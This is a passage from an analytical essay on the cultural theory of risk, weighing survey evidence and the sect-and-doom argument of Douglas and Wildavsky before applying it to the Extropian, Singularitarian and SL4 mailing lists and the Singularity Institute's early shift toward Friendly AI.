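Karl Dake, whose doctoral dissertation Wildavsky advised, published the first such studies in the early 1990s. He used two public opinion surveys of people in San Francisco and Oakland. The surveys weren't designed to test cultural theory, but Dake picked out statements that seemed to express the different worldviews. Respondents scored higher on hierarchy if they agreed that today's young people lack discipline, and higher on individualism if they agreed that the ablest people in America rise to the top. A scale for fatalism came later.

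Kahan reports two problems with these scales. Dake gave no figures for their reliability, and later researchers, including the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, often found that answers to the statements on one scale were only weakly correlated. People could also score high on several scales at once, and the theory makes no definite prediction about someone who scores as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

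Another weakness is that Dake's egalitarian scale partly measures distrust of technology. It includes the statements that big institutions and technological growth hinder sharing and brotherhood, and that misuse of scientific and expert knowledge is a very serious problem. If people who score high on this scale also fear nuclear power, part of the connection was built into the questionnaire.

Claire Marris and colleagues ran a similar survey in the 1990s, comparing people's worldviews with their ratings of various risks. Tansey and O'Riordan report that the highest correlation was 0.34. This means worldview accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in that rating, and for less in the others. Only 14 percent of the sample fitted clearly into one of the four categories. Together, the correlations formed a pattern, but the team wrote that they "make no claims for statistical support for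 cultural theory". A study by Sjöberg in Sweden had similar results.

Twelve percent is consistent with the second premise, which requires only that organization has some influence, and a single attitude rarely explains much of another. But the connection is too weak for anyone to safely infer a person's fears from her worldview, or the other way around.

Kahan's group at Yale tried to fix the measurements by replacing Dake's separate scales with two continuous ones, so that every respondent has a single point on the diagram. The grid scale runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, and the group scale runs from individualism to what they call communitarianism. One statement on the group scale is that the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives. In American samples the scales are reliable. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different statements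 move together, is consistently above the common minimum of 0.70.

Placing each person at a single point rules out the hierarchist egalitarian by design, but it doesn't show that people have only one worldview. Rayner would have expected the mixed answers that Kahan treats as a flaw in Dake's scales, and might have found them the most interesting part of the data.

Researchers still haven't settled on which questionnaire to use. In *Measuring cultural identities in cultural theory survey research*, Johnson and Swedlow (2024) had 697 Americans rate statements from several of the competing questionnaires to test whether the choice of questionnaire changes which culture a person seems to belong to.

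Surveys about AI have not tested the theory very directly. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, a 2026 study of American attitudes to AI and driving, uses a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 adults. It sorts them statistically into four classes by their answers to nine questions about AI. The most worried class, "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 percent of the sample. People who worried more about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other local road dangers as more serious, which the study presents as evidence for the cultural theory of risk.

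It is weak evidence, because cultural theory is about which dangers people select, and someone who rates every danger as serious hasn't selected any. She may worry about everything, or may like to tick the strongest answer. The study also doesn't measure grid or group, and uses political ideology, party and demographics to explain who falls into which class. The concerns it discusses are mostly bias, privacy, lost jobs and false information, which are not AI risk.

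The study cites earlier surveys finding that political conservatives tend to be more worried about AI than liberals, which is more awkward for the theory. Kahan describes the reverse for environmental danger, where people with hierarchical and individualist outlooks tend to be dismissive, and Dake's hierarchy scale reads much like a list of conservative opinions. A cultural theorist could answer that AI threatens things conservatives value, such as settled jobs or respect for human judgment. That may be so, but the theory hasn't made a prediction if it can explain either result after the fact.

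### Can anyone test a theory about groups?

Douglas's allies responded to the disappointing surveys by arguing that questionnaires on individuals do not test a theory about groups. Tansey and O'Riordan, who make this case at length, object that the surveys start with the individual, as Douglas had complained that students of risk usually did. They say the surveys replace the economists' one kind of human being with four, each with fixed preferences, and they compare the result to the Myers-Briggs personality test. Rayner advised them that it would be safest to stop calling individuals egalitarians or hierarchists.

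Some went further and doubted whether anyone should measure grid and group. Maleki and Hendriks (2015), in *Grid, Group, and Grade*, describe Douglas herself as wary of spelling the theory out in detailed measurements. Hampton, writing about how to define the two dimensions for research, warned that claims to have disproved a theory of this kind often rest on naive and literal readings of it, and drew a parallel with psychodynamic theory. The parallel will not reassure a skeptic, because Freud's ideas are the standard example of a theory whose defenders could explain away any result.

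The reply is right that a survey correlation between people's opinions about welfare and their fear of reactors can't show how a commune differs from a ministry. But if low correlations don't count against the second premise, then Kahan's better scales can't count in its favor either, however well they predict what individuals fear.

Researchers can still test the theory if they establish how groups are organized before examining the groups' beliefs. Wouters and Maesschalck (2014), in *Surveying organizational culture to explore grid-group cultural theory*, set out to build a questionnaire that measures an organization's culture. Melton also tried to choose survey questions about how people lived, not what they believed.

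Researchers have also compared groups directly. Douglas's favorite example is David Bloor's study of mathematics at three types of university in nineteenth-century Germany. She reports that how mathematicians dealt with a famous anomaly depended on where their department stood on the diagram. Frank Hendriks compared traffic planning in Munich and Birmingham, two cities with similar industrial histories, and used the theory to explain why the people of Munich had more reason to be satisfied. These studies are much closer to what the theory is about, but neither examines which dangers a group picks out, and the account of them comes from Douglas, the theory's founder. Tansey and O'Riordan consider the small number of applications the theory's main weakness.

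Fieldwork contradicted Douglas at least once, and she accepted the result. She admitted that her original picture of the sect came more from the diagram than from observation. She had reasoned that a group with a strong boundary and few internal rules would have weak leaders who worried constantly about members leaving. Researchers then studied small, closed, egalitarian religious communities in Israel. The wider society supported these communities with money and exemptions from military service, and their leaders had no particular fear of defection. Douglas concluded that there were many more kinds of enclave than she had assumed, and that the whole category needed restudying. Her concession matters well beyond Israel, because the 1982 account of why sects fear vast dangers starts from leaders who are afraid of losing their members.

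## Why egalitarian sects favor vast and hidden dangers

Members of a sect are free to leave. Officials stay in a ministry for the salary and pension, and traders stay in a market while they can make money, but neighbors who campaign together have no such financial reason to stay. Douglas and Wildavsky used this weakness to explain sectarian fears, arguing that a group without pay or authority holds together best if its members believe in a danger so large that leaving would feel like desertion.

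### From weak leaders to a threatened planet

A leader whose only punishment is expulsion can hardly punish anyone, because each expulsion shrinks the group. According to Douglas, leaders instead defend the group's boundary by calling all outsiders evil, so that a member who thinks of leaving has nowhere decent to go. She thought sects tend to see everything in black and white because of the danger of defection.

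If a sect sees the outside world as corrupt because some people there dominate others, its members have to live differently, so they treat one another as equals. Tansey and O'Riordan point out that equality is also partly a default for people who start a group with nobody in charge.

In Douglas's view, living as equals is difficult because ranks are the usual way of controlling jealousy, and groups without them struggle to make decisions. Hacking's review in The New York Review of Books mentions two remedies, drawing lots and choosing leaders whose duty is to stay almost invisible. Neither helps much with a serious disagreement, such as whether violence against the outside world is ever permissible. Nobody has the authority to settle it, so both sides appeal to first principles, and the losers may walk out. Wildavsky (1982) adds in *Pollution as Moral Coercion* that when sects accept charismatic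 leaders, these leaders tend to drive out their rivals.

Douglas and Wildavsky also drew on the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why people often fail to work for things they want. If a campaign cleans up a river, everyone who lives along it benefits, including people who didn't help, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Trade unions have dealt with this free-rider problem through compulsory membership and private benefits such as insurance, but a sect can't compel anyone and usually has little to hand out.

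A bigger danger might make members more willing to contribute, as some invented figures show. Suppose a member's $100 raises a campaign's chance of success by one in ten thousand. If a clean river is worth $5,000 to her, her expected gain is 50 cents, and she would do better to keep the money. If she thinks the campaign could save her life, which she values at $10 million, her expected gain is $1,000, and she pays without anyone ordering her to. But she has to believe that her small group can do something about the danger, because a catastrophe that nobody could avert would give her no reason to contribute or stay in the group.

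Wildavsky stated the conclusion more bluntly than the book did. In his account, people can repair a broken machine or replace a defective technology, but if the threat is to human life itself, gradual adjustment won't do, and only a radical change toward the sect's own way of living will save the planet. He called the habit of bringing immense future risks into the present the "Armageddon complex". He argued that the prospect of doom keeps a sect's members together and gives a small group a way to threaten a much stronger establishment.

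Similar reasoning explains the other features. A local danger is less useful to a sect because the company responsible may clean it up, or the people nearby may move away. Tansey and O'Riordan quote a passage from *Risk and Culture* in which Douglas and Wildavsky say that global issues serve sects best and call physical nature "their best substitute for God". Hidden dangers are useful because nobody can prove they have gone away, since harm that hasn't appeared yet may appear in thirty years. They also let the sect accuse somebody of concealing them. An involuntary danger means that somebody imposed it, and an irreversible one means that the culprit can never make amends. Wildavsky remarks that a nice society would never do such things. He also observes that Adam Smith made the opposite case, that markets bring hidden, involuntary and irreversible benefits.

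Besides using fear, a sect can keep its members by promising a perfect age to come for those who deserve it, as Tansey and O'Riordan describe. This promise gives every member prestige without ranking any of them. A group can use both methods by predicting ruin if the world ignores its warning and paradise if the world listens.

### A short future

A catastrophe five hundred years away would hold few groups together, so members have to believe the end is near. Steve Rayner, a former student of Douglas, tried to explain why they do. *Diagram of Theory* dates his doctoral dissertation, a grid and group study of sectarian organization on the far left, to 1979. In *The perception of time and space in egalitarian sects* (1982), he argued that living in a small, strongly bounded group of equals shrinks people's sense of time and makes one period seem much like another. The paper's subtitle calls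 the sects' outlook "a Millenarian cosmology", meaning that they expect a sudden and total transformation of the world.

Michael Thompson, working separately, suggested how this might happen. In a hierarchy, people make claims in the name of ancestors and descendants. A man may expect obedience because his grandfather founded the firm, or because he is looking after it for his grandchildren. Equals can't accept such claims without accepting that some members count for more than others, so they lose the habit of thinking far back or far ahead. If their present is also full of evil, they may easily believe that something decisive is about to happen. According to Wildavsky, members of a hierarchy expect their institution to last, so they can leave long-term problems to their successors, who will correct their mistakes as they corrected their predecessors'.

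Douglas welcomed Rayner's idea, writing that if further research supported it, it would give a precise account of the conditions under which people can believe that doomsday or paradise will arrive next week. The far left is a hard place to test the idea, because Marxists already expect a revolution, and that doctrine could shorten a member's view of the future even in a group without equality. Comparing egalitarian groups with ranked parties that read the same books would be more informative. Wildavsky counts communists in power among the technological optimists, alongside capitalists, which suggests that doctrine isn't the only influence, but he was deducing their optimism from their hierarchies as much as reporting it.

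### The Anabaptists and the conservationists

The best comparisons in *Risk and Culture* are between groups that have much in common but differ in how they rank their members. The Amish and the Hutterites both descend from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century Protestant movement, and both keep apart from the world. Hacking summarizes Douglas and Wildavsky's analysis of the two groups.

| | Amish of Pennsylvania | Hutterites of South Dakota and Alberta |
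|---|---|---|
| **Rank** | Members are equals and choose leaders by lot | Every person has a status |
| **Technology** | No modern tools, no radio, no rubber on buggy wheels | The best modern equipment |
| **Illness** | A strong preference for nature cures | The best available clinics |
| **Growth** | When land ran out, they split angrily into strict and relaxed branches | At 150 members a community divides in two, both halves pack, and a lot decides which one leaves |

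The last row fits the argument particularly well. The Hutterites expect to divide and have a procedure for it, so nobody has to decide who must go. But the two peoples differ in more than rank. Hutterites own their property in common, so someone who leaves takes almost nothing, and that alone might keep a community together. The comparison supports a link between equality, distrust of technology and bitter splits. But neither people campaigns against a worldwide catastrophe, so the comparison can't support the further claim that equality leads people to fear for the planet.

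The history of the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth comes closer to supporting that claim. The Sierra Club grew rapidly under the energetic David Brower. Its traditional members worried that the growth would destroy the club's character, a fear Douglas and Wildavsky considered typical of hierarchies. The traditionalists won a vote, and Brower left. He founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and fought pollution, while the Sierra Club went on with its hikes and its defense of the wilderness.

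But Brower had his fears before he founded the organization. He had already fallen out with the Sierra Club's board because he opposed a nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon in California that the board was prepared to accept. People who shared his worries presumably followed him. The split therefore looks at least as much like people forming a group around a fear they already had as like a group teaching its members what to fear.

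Alarming language isn't confined to sects, either. Hacking quotes a mailing that began "Do you want to make a deal with the devil?" It came from the Nature Conservancy, a land-buying charity that few would call a sect. He liked the pattern Douglas and Wildavsky had found, but he called their evidence a rich collection of anecdotes and their theory a "scanty and ill-tested theoretical map".

### What happened to the Clamshell Alliance

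Later researchers looked more closely at one of the book's examples, the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Its members soon disagreed sharply over strategy and eventually split into factions. Kretschmer, reviewing research on schism in political movements, describes similar trouble in Students for a Democratic Society, the American anti-war organization of the 1960s, whose participatory structure couldn't cope with the differences of opinion that came with growth. Decentralized groups with flat authority are in general far more likely to split, so the claim that equality tends to lead to schism has good support outside cultural theory.

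The next step has less evidence behind it. The alliance's members already believed in a danger about as vast, hidden and irreversible as a danger can be, and that belief did not hold them together. They may have stayed together longer because of it, as a defender could argue, but showing this would require a comparison with a similar group that had a smaller worry, and neither the book nor its defenders provide one.

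Downey (1986), in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, also found a different causal order. In Downey's analysis, the members' anti-nuclear ideology came first and gave the alliance its egalitarian identity, which then shaped the strategies they chose and their later attempts to change them. Hacking had read Douglas and Wildavsky as saying that a group and its danger create each other, and on that reading Downey's sequence describes half of the process. But it contradicts any version of their theory in which the organization has to come first.

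Groups may also choose equality on principle rather than by default. Polletta and Hoban point out in *Why Consensus?* that activists have long defended consensus and rotating leadership as a model of the democratic society they hope to create. People who choose equality for political reasons may choose which dangers to stress for the same reasons. But Polletta and Hoban also find that activists understood the purpose of these practices differently in different periods. Radical pacifists of the 1940s valued their cooperative organizations for sustaining committed members, which is much closer to Douglas's concern with holding a group together. They didn't need an approaching catastrophe, though, because their shared life sustained them.

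Other critics looked for causes of protest outside the group. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (Adair, 2001) traces the Clamshell protest to Seabrook itself, where the industry defended its plans most visibly and in doing so gave many people a sense of injustice. Manuel Klausner, a libertarian lawyer who replied to Wildavsky's paper, objected that the anti-nuclear movement drew some of its strength from people with no sectarian leanings who rationally feared the nuclear arms race. He also thought a libertarian could consistently expect doom, so long as the remedy involved no coercion. Wildavsky had described individualists as optimists, so if Klausner is right, a prophecy of doom is weaker evidence of a sect than Wildavsky supposed.

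### Can a benefit explain a belief?

The 1982 argument is a functional explanation, one that explains a belief by its benefit to the group that holds it. A well-known difficulty with such explanations is that a benefit doesn't by itself explain what produces it. Rain benefits umbrella sellers, for example, but that isn't why it rains. The benefit of a belief comes after the belief, so a functional explanation has to show how the benefit leads the group to adopt or keep it.

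Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, listed what such an explanation has to establish. Suppose the aim is to explain a belief or practice X by its benefit Y to a group Z. Elster's conditions are:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The people in Z do not recognize Y, or at least do not recognize that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going, through a chain of causes that passes through Z.

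He thought that social scientists seldom established the last of these.

For a sect, X is the belief in a vast danger from outside, Y is members staying, and Z is the sect. The history of the Clamshell Alliance casts some doubt on whether the belief does make members stay. It is easy to grant that the sect benefits when they do. The conditions that this benefit be unintended and unrecognized are harder to square with Wildavsky's account. He wrote that sectarianism "needs a strategy" to keep its members together, and that nuclear power attracted opposition because it was the most useful symbol. If activists pick a fear because they know it is useful, they are calculating, and a functional explanation adds nothing. It would also mean they were acting in bad faith, and Wildavsky gave no evidence of that. Hacking's summary of the book fits Elster's conditions much better. In it, sect members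 are sure that everyone inside is equal and good, and are amazed when a split occurs.

Douglas took up Elster's challenge in *How Institutions Think* (1986) by putting her argument into the form of X, Y and Z. She described several mutually reinforcing feedback loops in a small voluntary community. Members threaten to leave whenever the group asks too much of them, which keeps the leaders weak, and weak leaders can't stop the threats. To limit free riding, members insist that everyone take part fully and equally, which sharpens the group's boundary. With no judge to settle their quarrels, they accuse one another of betraying the founding principles to the enemy outside, and so come to share a belief in a conspiracy. Nobody plans any of this, and the members need not understand it.

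The public management scholar Perri 6 (2014) argues in *Elementary forms and their dynamics* that ritual drives such loops. Douglas used the term mainly for small everyday routines rather than grand ceremonies. Each meeting at which members denounce outsiders makes the next denunciation feel more natural. Perri 6 adds that the process can undo itself, because a group that keeps intensifying its own way of organizing eventually disappoints its members, who then turn to another.

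Douglas shows that a belief in wicked outsiders can sustain itself without anybody intending it, which answers Elster's objection in principle. But her loops explain a sharp boundary and a suspicion of traitors, not a belief that the planet is threatened. They also explain why a belief persists better than they explain why it began. She offered them as a reconstruction, without records of actual communities that would show each cause producing its effect.

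A simpler mechanism, differences in how long groups last, might explain part of the pattern. If ten protest groups have a local complaint and ten have a worldwide one, the local groups will win or lose within a few years and disband, while the others can never be sure that they have finished. A decade later, most of the surviving groups will fear for the planet, though no group chose its danger in order to survive. This would be a real connection between sects and catastrophes, but it would not explain why any one group took up its cause.

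Kahan looked for the missing causes in individuals, and he lists attention to social and psychological mechanisms as one of the features that distinguish his version of the theory. People tend to believe evidence that suits their group and to trust experts who seem to share their values. This can sustain a belief, but people in hierarchies and markets do the same, so these habits can't explain why sects fear especially large dangers.

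### Enclaves with money and friends

Douglas later doubted the first step, the leader's fear of losing members, which researchers had not found in the Israeli religious communities. She had expected groups of equals to become poor, so that the young would want to leave, and to be good only at short, sharp protests. But the Israeli communities had public money, shared supplies and information with one another, and planned campaigns together against common enemies. Douglas credited Emmanuel Sivan, who co-wrote *Strong Religion* (2003), with teaching her that a group's surroundings matter as well as its internal arrangements.

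She also came to think that communication technology had made enclaves far more effective. One of her examples was Shaul Mishal and Maoz Rosenthal's study of Islamist terrorist organizations, whose members could summon affiliated groups, strike together and then disperse. Another came from Nepal, where activists opposed high dams that business interests and the bureaucracy favored. Dipak Gyawali, an engineer and former minister, described how the activists quickly won support from human rights programs and charities abroad, although they won no significant compromise.

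The Nepalese activists do not fit the original argument well. Douglas counts them as an enclave, but the dangers they chose were the forced removal of villagers, the impoverishment of nearby farmers and the loss of local authority. None of these was hidden or worldwide. Perhaps a group with allies abroad and a clear grievance at home does not need to invoke a larger danger.

The revision mainly weakens Wildavsky's idea that doom helps leaders keep their members, since leaders who aren't worried about defection have less reason to frighten them. A small group may still want a threat big enough to make a government act. An enclave that lives comfortably on government money has little reason to use doom for either purpose. The prediction therefore applies best to groups that are easy to leave, short of resources and opposed to the powerful.

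Such groups need not be on the left. 6 notes that the label "egalitarian" misled readers by suggesting an ideology about sharing wealth, when people of very different politics can think in a sectarian way. This is partly why Douglas came to prefer "enclave", which describes only a group's boundary.

### What a sect's danger should look like

The mechanism predicts several features of the danger a sect chooses, but some are better evidence than others of how the sect works. Anyone who worries about nuclear war worries about something vast and irreversible, so those two features are weak evidence. Whom members blame and what remedy they propose are stronger evidence, because the danger itself does less to determine them.

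| Feature of the danger | Why it would suit a sect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vast: it threatens everyone | It outweighs the reasons for leaving or letting others do the work | Members mostly discuss local or limited harms |
| Irreversible | Repair and compromise are useless | Members expect to learn from small accidents |
| Hidden | Nobody can show that it has gone away | Members say what evidence would end their worry |
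| Involuntary | Somebody has imposed it on the innocent | Members see it as a gamble people chose to take |
| Near | It leaves no time for gradual change | Members place it centuries away |
| Caused by corrupt outsiders | It makes leaving the group shameful | Members blame no one, or blame themselves |
| Avertable, but only by radical change | The group's effort counts, and its way of life is the answer | Members propose a technical repair that established institutions could carry out |
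| A matter of good against evil | Nobody needs the authority to weigh costs against benefits | Members argue openly about trade-offs and probabilities |

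## The transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s and early 2000s

The account of why sects fear vast dangers applies to AI risk only if premise 4 is true and the early carriers were sects. This section starts with the Extropians and the smaller lists that Yudkowsky started from among them, because they came first. Their archives, rules and founding documents contain answers to most of the seven questions for groups that left only records.

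### The Extropians list

Anyone could subscribe to the Extropians list or read its posts in a public archive. McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, posted the file that new subscribers received. Its rules, mostly about manners, asked members to quote sparingly, put "META:" in front of posts about the list itself, and keep their quarrels to private email. Someone with a grievance could complain to the list administrator, who acted as judge under a "private legal code", and a second official heard appeals.

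The Extropians appointed someone to settle quarrels, which suits a market better than a sect, where nobody has that authority. The file also recommends David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues that private firms could replace the courts and the police.

Members of the list had few obligations beyond good behavior. People who wanted to be more involved could go to conferences and local meetings, or join the Extropy Institute for $40, or $1,000 as a "Sponsor".

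The list did have a boundary, but it was drawn around opinions more than people. Under the fourth rule, members were not there to debate the basics, and according to the file, anyone who argued for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect a rebuttal and then silence. The Observer (1995) also described outward signs of membership, including Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake, the greeting "Upward and Outward!" and new surnames, as when Max O'Connor became Max More. Newspaper profiles tend to pick out the most colorful members, so it is hard to know how many subscribers did any of this.

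More had the most authority, but he used it lightly. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked the whole list to criticize his draft revision of the group's creed. One member's complaint that it endorsed capitalism much more strongly than the previous version survives in a reply, *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*. In October More announced that he had replaced the principle of "Spontaneous Order" with one called "Open Society".

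Three years later, Whitaker (2001), in *'exi-liberty' list created*, invited "hardcore libertarians" to a separate list, where most of the recent talk was about buying guns and training with them. The wish for a separate list suggests the main one had become politically mixed. More (2001), in *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*, told Whitaker to go ahead but not to use the prefix "exi", because the Extropy Institute did not sponsor the list. More was protecting a name, as a company would, whereas the sect leader of *Risk and Culture* would have worried about the people leaving.

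On this evidence, the Extropians were closer to individualist organization than to a sect. In *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007), a hostile blogger placed them in both categories by calling Extropianism a "technophilic libertopian cult", and also described it as a symptom of the 1990s internet boom. The handshakes support "cult", but the open membership, the appeals procedure and the freedom to found rival lists are stronger evidence for "libertopian".

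### What the Extropians feared

Cultural theory makes a clear prediction about such people. They should trust technology and fear whoever interferes with it.

The Extropian creed matches this description almost line by line. In 1996 it had five principles, including "Dynamic Optimism" and "Boundless Expansion". *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More, 1998), has seven. In it, More prefers "bargaining over battling, and exchange over compulsion", sees no shortage of resources that would limit growth, and calls timidity and stagnation "unworthy of us". He writes that innovation "excites rather than frightens us", and that forcibly suppressing bad ideas is more dangerous than the ideas themselves.

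In 2004 More extended this into the Proactionary Principle, his answer to the precautionary principle, which tells people to hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. More argued that people should be free to innovate by default. In his view, bans also do harm, because people go without whatever the technology would have given them, and anyone weighing a restriction should count those losses along with the harm it prevents.

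The creed also discouraged habitual worrying, which made it very different from the principles of a protest movement. Extropians were to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and negativism", and to be for things rather than against them.

The list was sometimes less serene. A thread of March 2001 was titled "ENTROPIAN ALERT! Another warning for us to organize". An "entropian" is evidently the opposite of an Extropian, and having a word for the enemy is a sectarian trait. When the novelist Charlie Stross remarked that the group needed critics, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: ENTROPIAN ALERT!*, answered that it had a useful one in Samantha Atkins, while the people under discussion were "just panicking over the basics". The enemies here are people who fear technology, as the theory predicts for individualists.

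The evidence so far fits the prediction well, but the Extropians also talked about technology that could kill everyone. The welcome file's reading list includes both Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, which argues that people will not run out of resources, and Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which has a chapter warning that self-copying machines and thinking machines could threaten all life on Earth. Members were arguing about AI and human extinction by 1996.

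In September 1998, during the debate about Vinge's singularity, a member who signed himself den Otter urged others to start preparing (den Otter, 1998, *Singularity mailing list*). He wanted them to watch AI, nanotechnology and brain implants closely, and to get rich "by any effective means" so that they could set up a research facility for superintelligence. That, he wrote, would give them "a real chance of success". Members were already starting separate lists, one on superintelligence and one on preparing for and surviving the singularity.

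Den Otter took the danger from AI seriously and proposed to deal with it as an entrepreneur would. He is an example of Klausner's point, against Wildavsky, that believers in free markets can also expect doom.

To find out how typical he was, a researcher could use the public archive to count how many threads each year were about regulation and how many were about technological catastrophe. Without such a count, the claim that the Extropians mostly feared interference rests on their creed and on individual messages, and a creed is better evidence of what its author hoped members would feel than of what they felt.

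### Yudkowsky's two lists

Yudkowsky's Singularitarians list opened on 11 April 1999. (Its charter gives "Sunday, March 11th", but that was a Thursday.) According to Yudkowsky, people had complained that the Extropians list had too many poor posts and that nobody on it had the resources to do anything. He therefore decided to approve each member himself. Applicants he didn't know had to send him their intended first post, a reason he should be begging them to join, or details such as what they could contribute and which known Extropians could vouch for them.

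The charter is more sect-like than anything the Extropians wrote, in that it sets a strong boundary around the group with little rank inside it, at least on paper. Members were to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the writer marked them public. Yudkowsky would summarily remove anyone who published private messages, wandered off topic or couldn't spell. One of the subject labels was "TRIBE", for events that "bind us together as a community". But he disclaimed any authority over other Singularitarians, and he wanted at least 80 percent support in a vote before anyone spoke for them collectively.

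But he chose members in a way Douglas would have associated with the market. The standards for entry were "sensitive to supply and demand". The movement had plenty of smart people but not enough money, so he expected to let in any millionaire who was even mildly interested.

SL4 came ten months later and lasted longer. It was named after a scale Yudkowsky had devised to measure how much future technology a person can cope with. As the Foresight Institute explained it, people find their level by asking which technologies they can face with "calm acceptance". Technologies at lower levels bore them, and those at higher levels seem flaky. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, from October 2000, Yudkowsky complained that list members had started using the scale to describe what fascinated people instead, and he put New Agers at about minus three because pyramids could still impress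 them.

The scale gave members a private way to rank outsiders, which strengthens the group's boundary. But it is an odd sign of membership for a group of alarmed people, because its highest level describes someone who isn't alarmed by anything.

In 2002 Yudkowsky described SL4, which had moderators, as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. The SL4 chat page, from around 2004, implies that the chat room was sometimes friendly to beginners but the mailing list never was. The Extropians also had a rule against debating the basics, so the two lists differed mostly in enforcement. Yudkowsky had wanted the Extropians list to be stricter. In *Re: META: List discipline*, a June 1999 message with the signature "Voting for Libertarians", he asked for a "definite (and enforced) limit" on stale arguments about fundamentals.

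The table sets the three lists side by side.

| | Extropians list | Singularitarians list | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may join?** | Anyone | People Yudkowsky approves | No sign of vetting |
| **How much time does it take?** | As much as members like; traffic is heavy | Little; most posts are announcements | Probably as much as members like |
| **How far does it reach into work and home?** | Conferences and local meetings | Members offer one another money, advice and business partners | The Singularity Institute recruits volunteers and staff there |
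| **Who holds rank?** | More, the administrator and an adjudicator | Yudkowsky, as gatekeeper | Yudkowsky, as founder, and the moderators |
| **What rules bind members?** | Good manners; no debating the basics | Practical topics only; keep posts private | Advanced topics only |
| **How does the group punish offenders?** | Formal complaint and ruling, then censure or removal | Immediate removal | Moderation |
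| **What does leaving cost?** | Probably little | Probably little; Yudkowsky refers people he removes back to the Extropians | Probably little for most |

SL4 had a firmer boundary than the Extropians list and a looser one than the Singularitarians list. None of the three was close to the convent or commune that Douglas had in mind at the high end of the group axis. According to the SL4 page, its chat room, the Extropians' chat room and one called "#immortal" drew many of the same people, so someone who left SL4 could still meet many of them in the other rooms.

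Yudkowsky is an exception. In 2004 the Singularity Institute was raising money for what it called his subsistence salary, and if he had left he would have lost his job, his cause and most of his colleagues.

### From racing to build AI to refusing to start

Yudkowsky feared human extinction before he feared AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he described nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and superintelligent AI as what would save it. He reasoned that once people could fight wars with nanotechnology, they might sterilize the planet, so somebody had to create a mind powerful enough to prevent this before then. He set a target of 2010 and would have preferred 2005.

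Yudkowsky's plan relied on a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its greater intelligence to do so again. He thought no single team could afford to write one. He proposed to publish the core of the program for volunteers to improve, and to build an industry around it by selling businesses tools that made software cheaper to write. Information technology already accounted for half of American capital spending, so he expected the profit motive to drive much of the development. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the prototype and the final project.

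The threats he saw to the plan were typical of an individualist. He expected the public to react badly and told readers to be ready to fight regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed. The project might have to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because it would have given regulators and protesters a tempting target. He thought the plan would go most smoothly if politicians kept out and the "citadels of technophobia" were busy worrying about something else.

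The Singularity Institute, which he founded in July 2000, took over the goal but changed the method. By 2001 he had added a note to the plan saying that a private research team would now design the seed AI and that the Institute did not intend to publish its work as it went along. He gave the technical reason that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had thought. So the effort became more closed before its members clearly saw AI as the main danger.

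The Institute's founding aim already included the word "Friendly", but the aim was to create a Friendly AI, and the urgency came from the race with nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length design for an AI whose goals would stay benevolent while it rewrote itself. Its glossary runs to more than forty pages in one edition, which suggests how much private vocabulary a newcomer to SL4 had to learn. Drexler endorsed the book, as did Ben Goertzel, the chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, so the Institute was not cutting itself off from others in the field.

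By 2004 the priorities had changed. The Institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, posted to SL4 by Emerson (2004), announced a policy of not starting any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until the Institute had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. Work could not responsibly begin until Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI was far enough along. Faster hardware had been something to wish for in 1999, but a new page on the website explained why Moore's Law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, was "no friend" to Friendly AI research.

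The change was not complete. In the same bulletin, the Institute still advised people who wanted to bring the singularity closer to speed up AI, and it was recruiting programmers to build what it hoped would be the world's first artificial general intelligence. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The Institute had also begun trying to warn the public. It planned to accompany the film *I, Robot* with a website explaining why Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics might not make an AI moral.

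Three years later, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. Bailey was reporting on a conference at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts that about 600 people attended.

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in 2008. He recalled that in the 1990s he had believed any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. On that view, there was nothing to fear from building one quickly. He said he had adopted the belief for poor reasons and then become skilled at defending it. By 2008 his reputation rested on the opposite opinion, which is a reason to treat his recollections with caution, but the documents of 1999 and 2004 confirm the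 general direction of the change.

### Did the boundary come before the alarm?

If libertarians on an open mailing list were the first to raise the alarm about AI, that counts against cultural theory, which predicts that people organized that way will be relaxed about technology. A defender can reply that the Extropians never made AI risk their cause, and that the alarm took hold only after a smaller group had drawn a boundary between itself and outsiders, as the theory predicts.

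The dates give the defender's case some support. The restricted list opened in April 1999 and SL4 in February 2000, while the policy against starting a dangerous project first appears in a 2004 document. The Extropian creed also supports the case, because it asked members to dismiss gloom, which made the group poorly suited to people who wanted to spend years discussing how the world might end. SL4 let them do so without answering the same beginners' objections every month.

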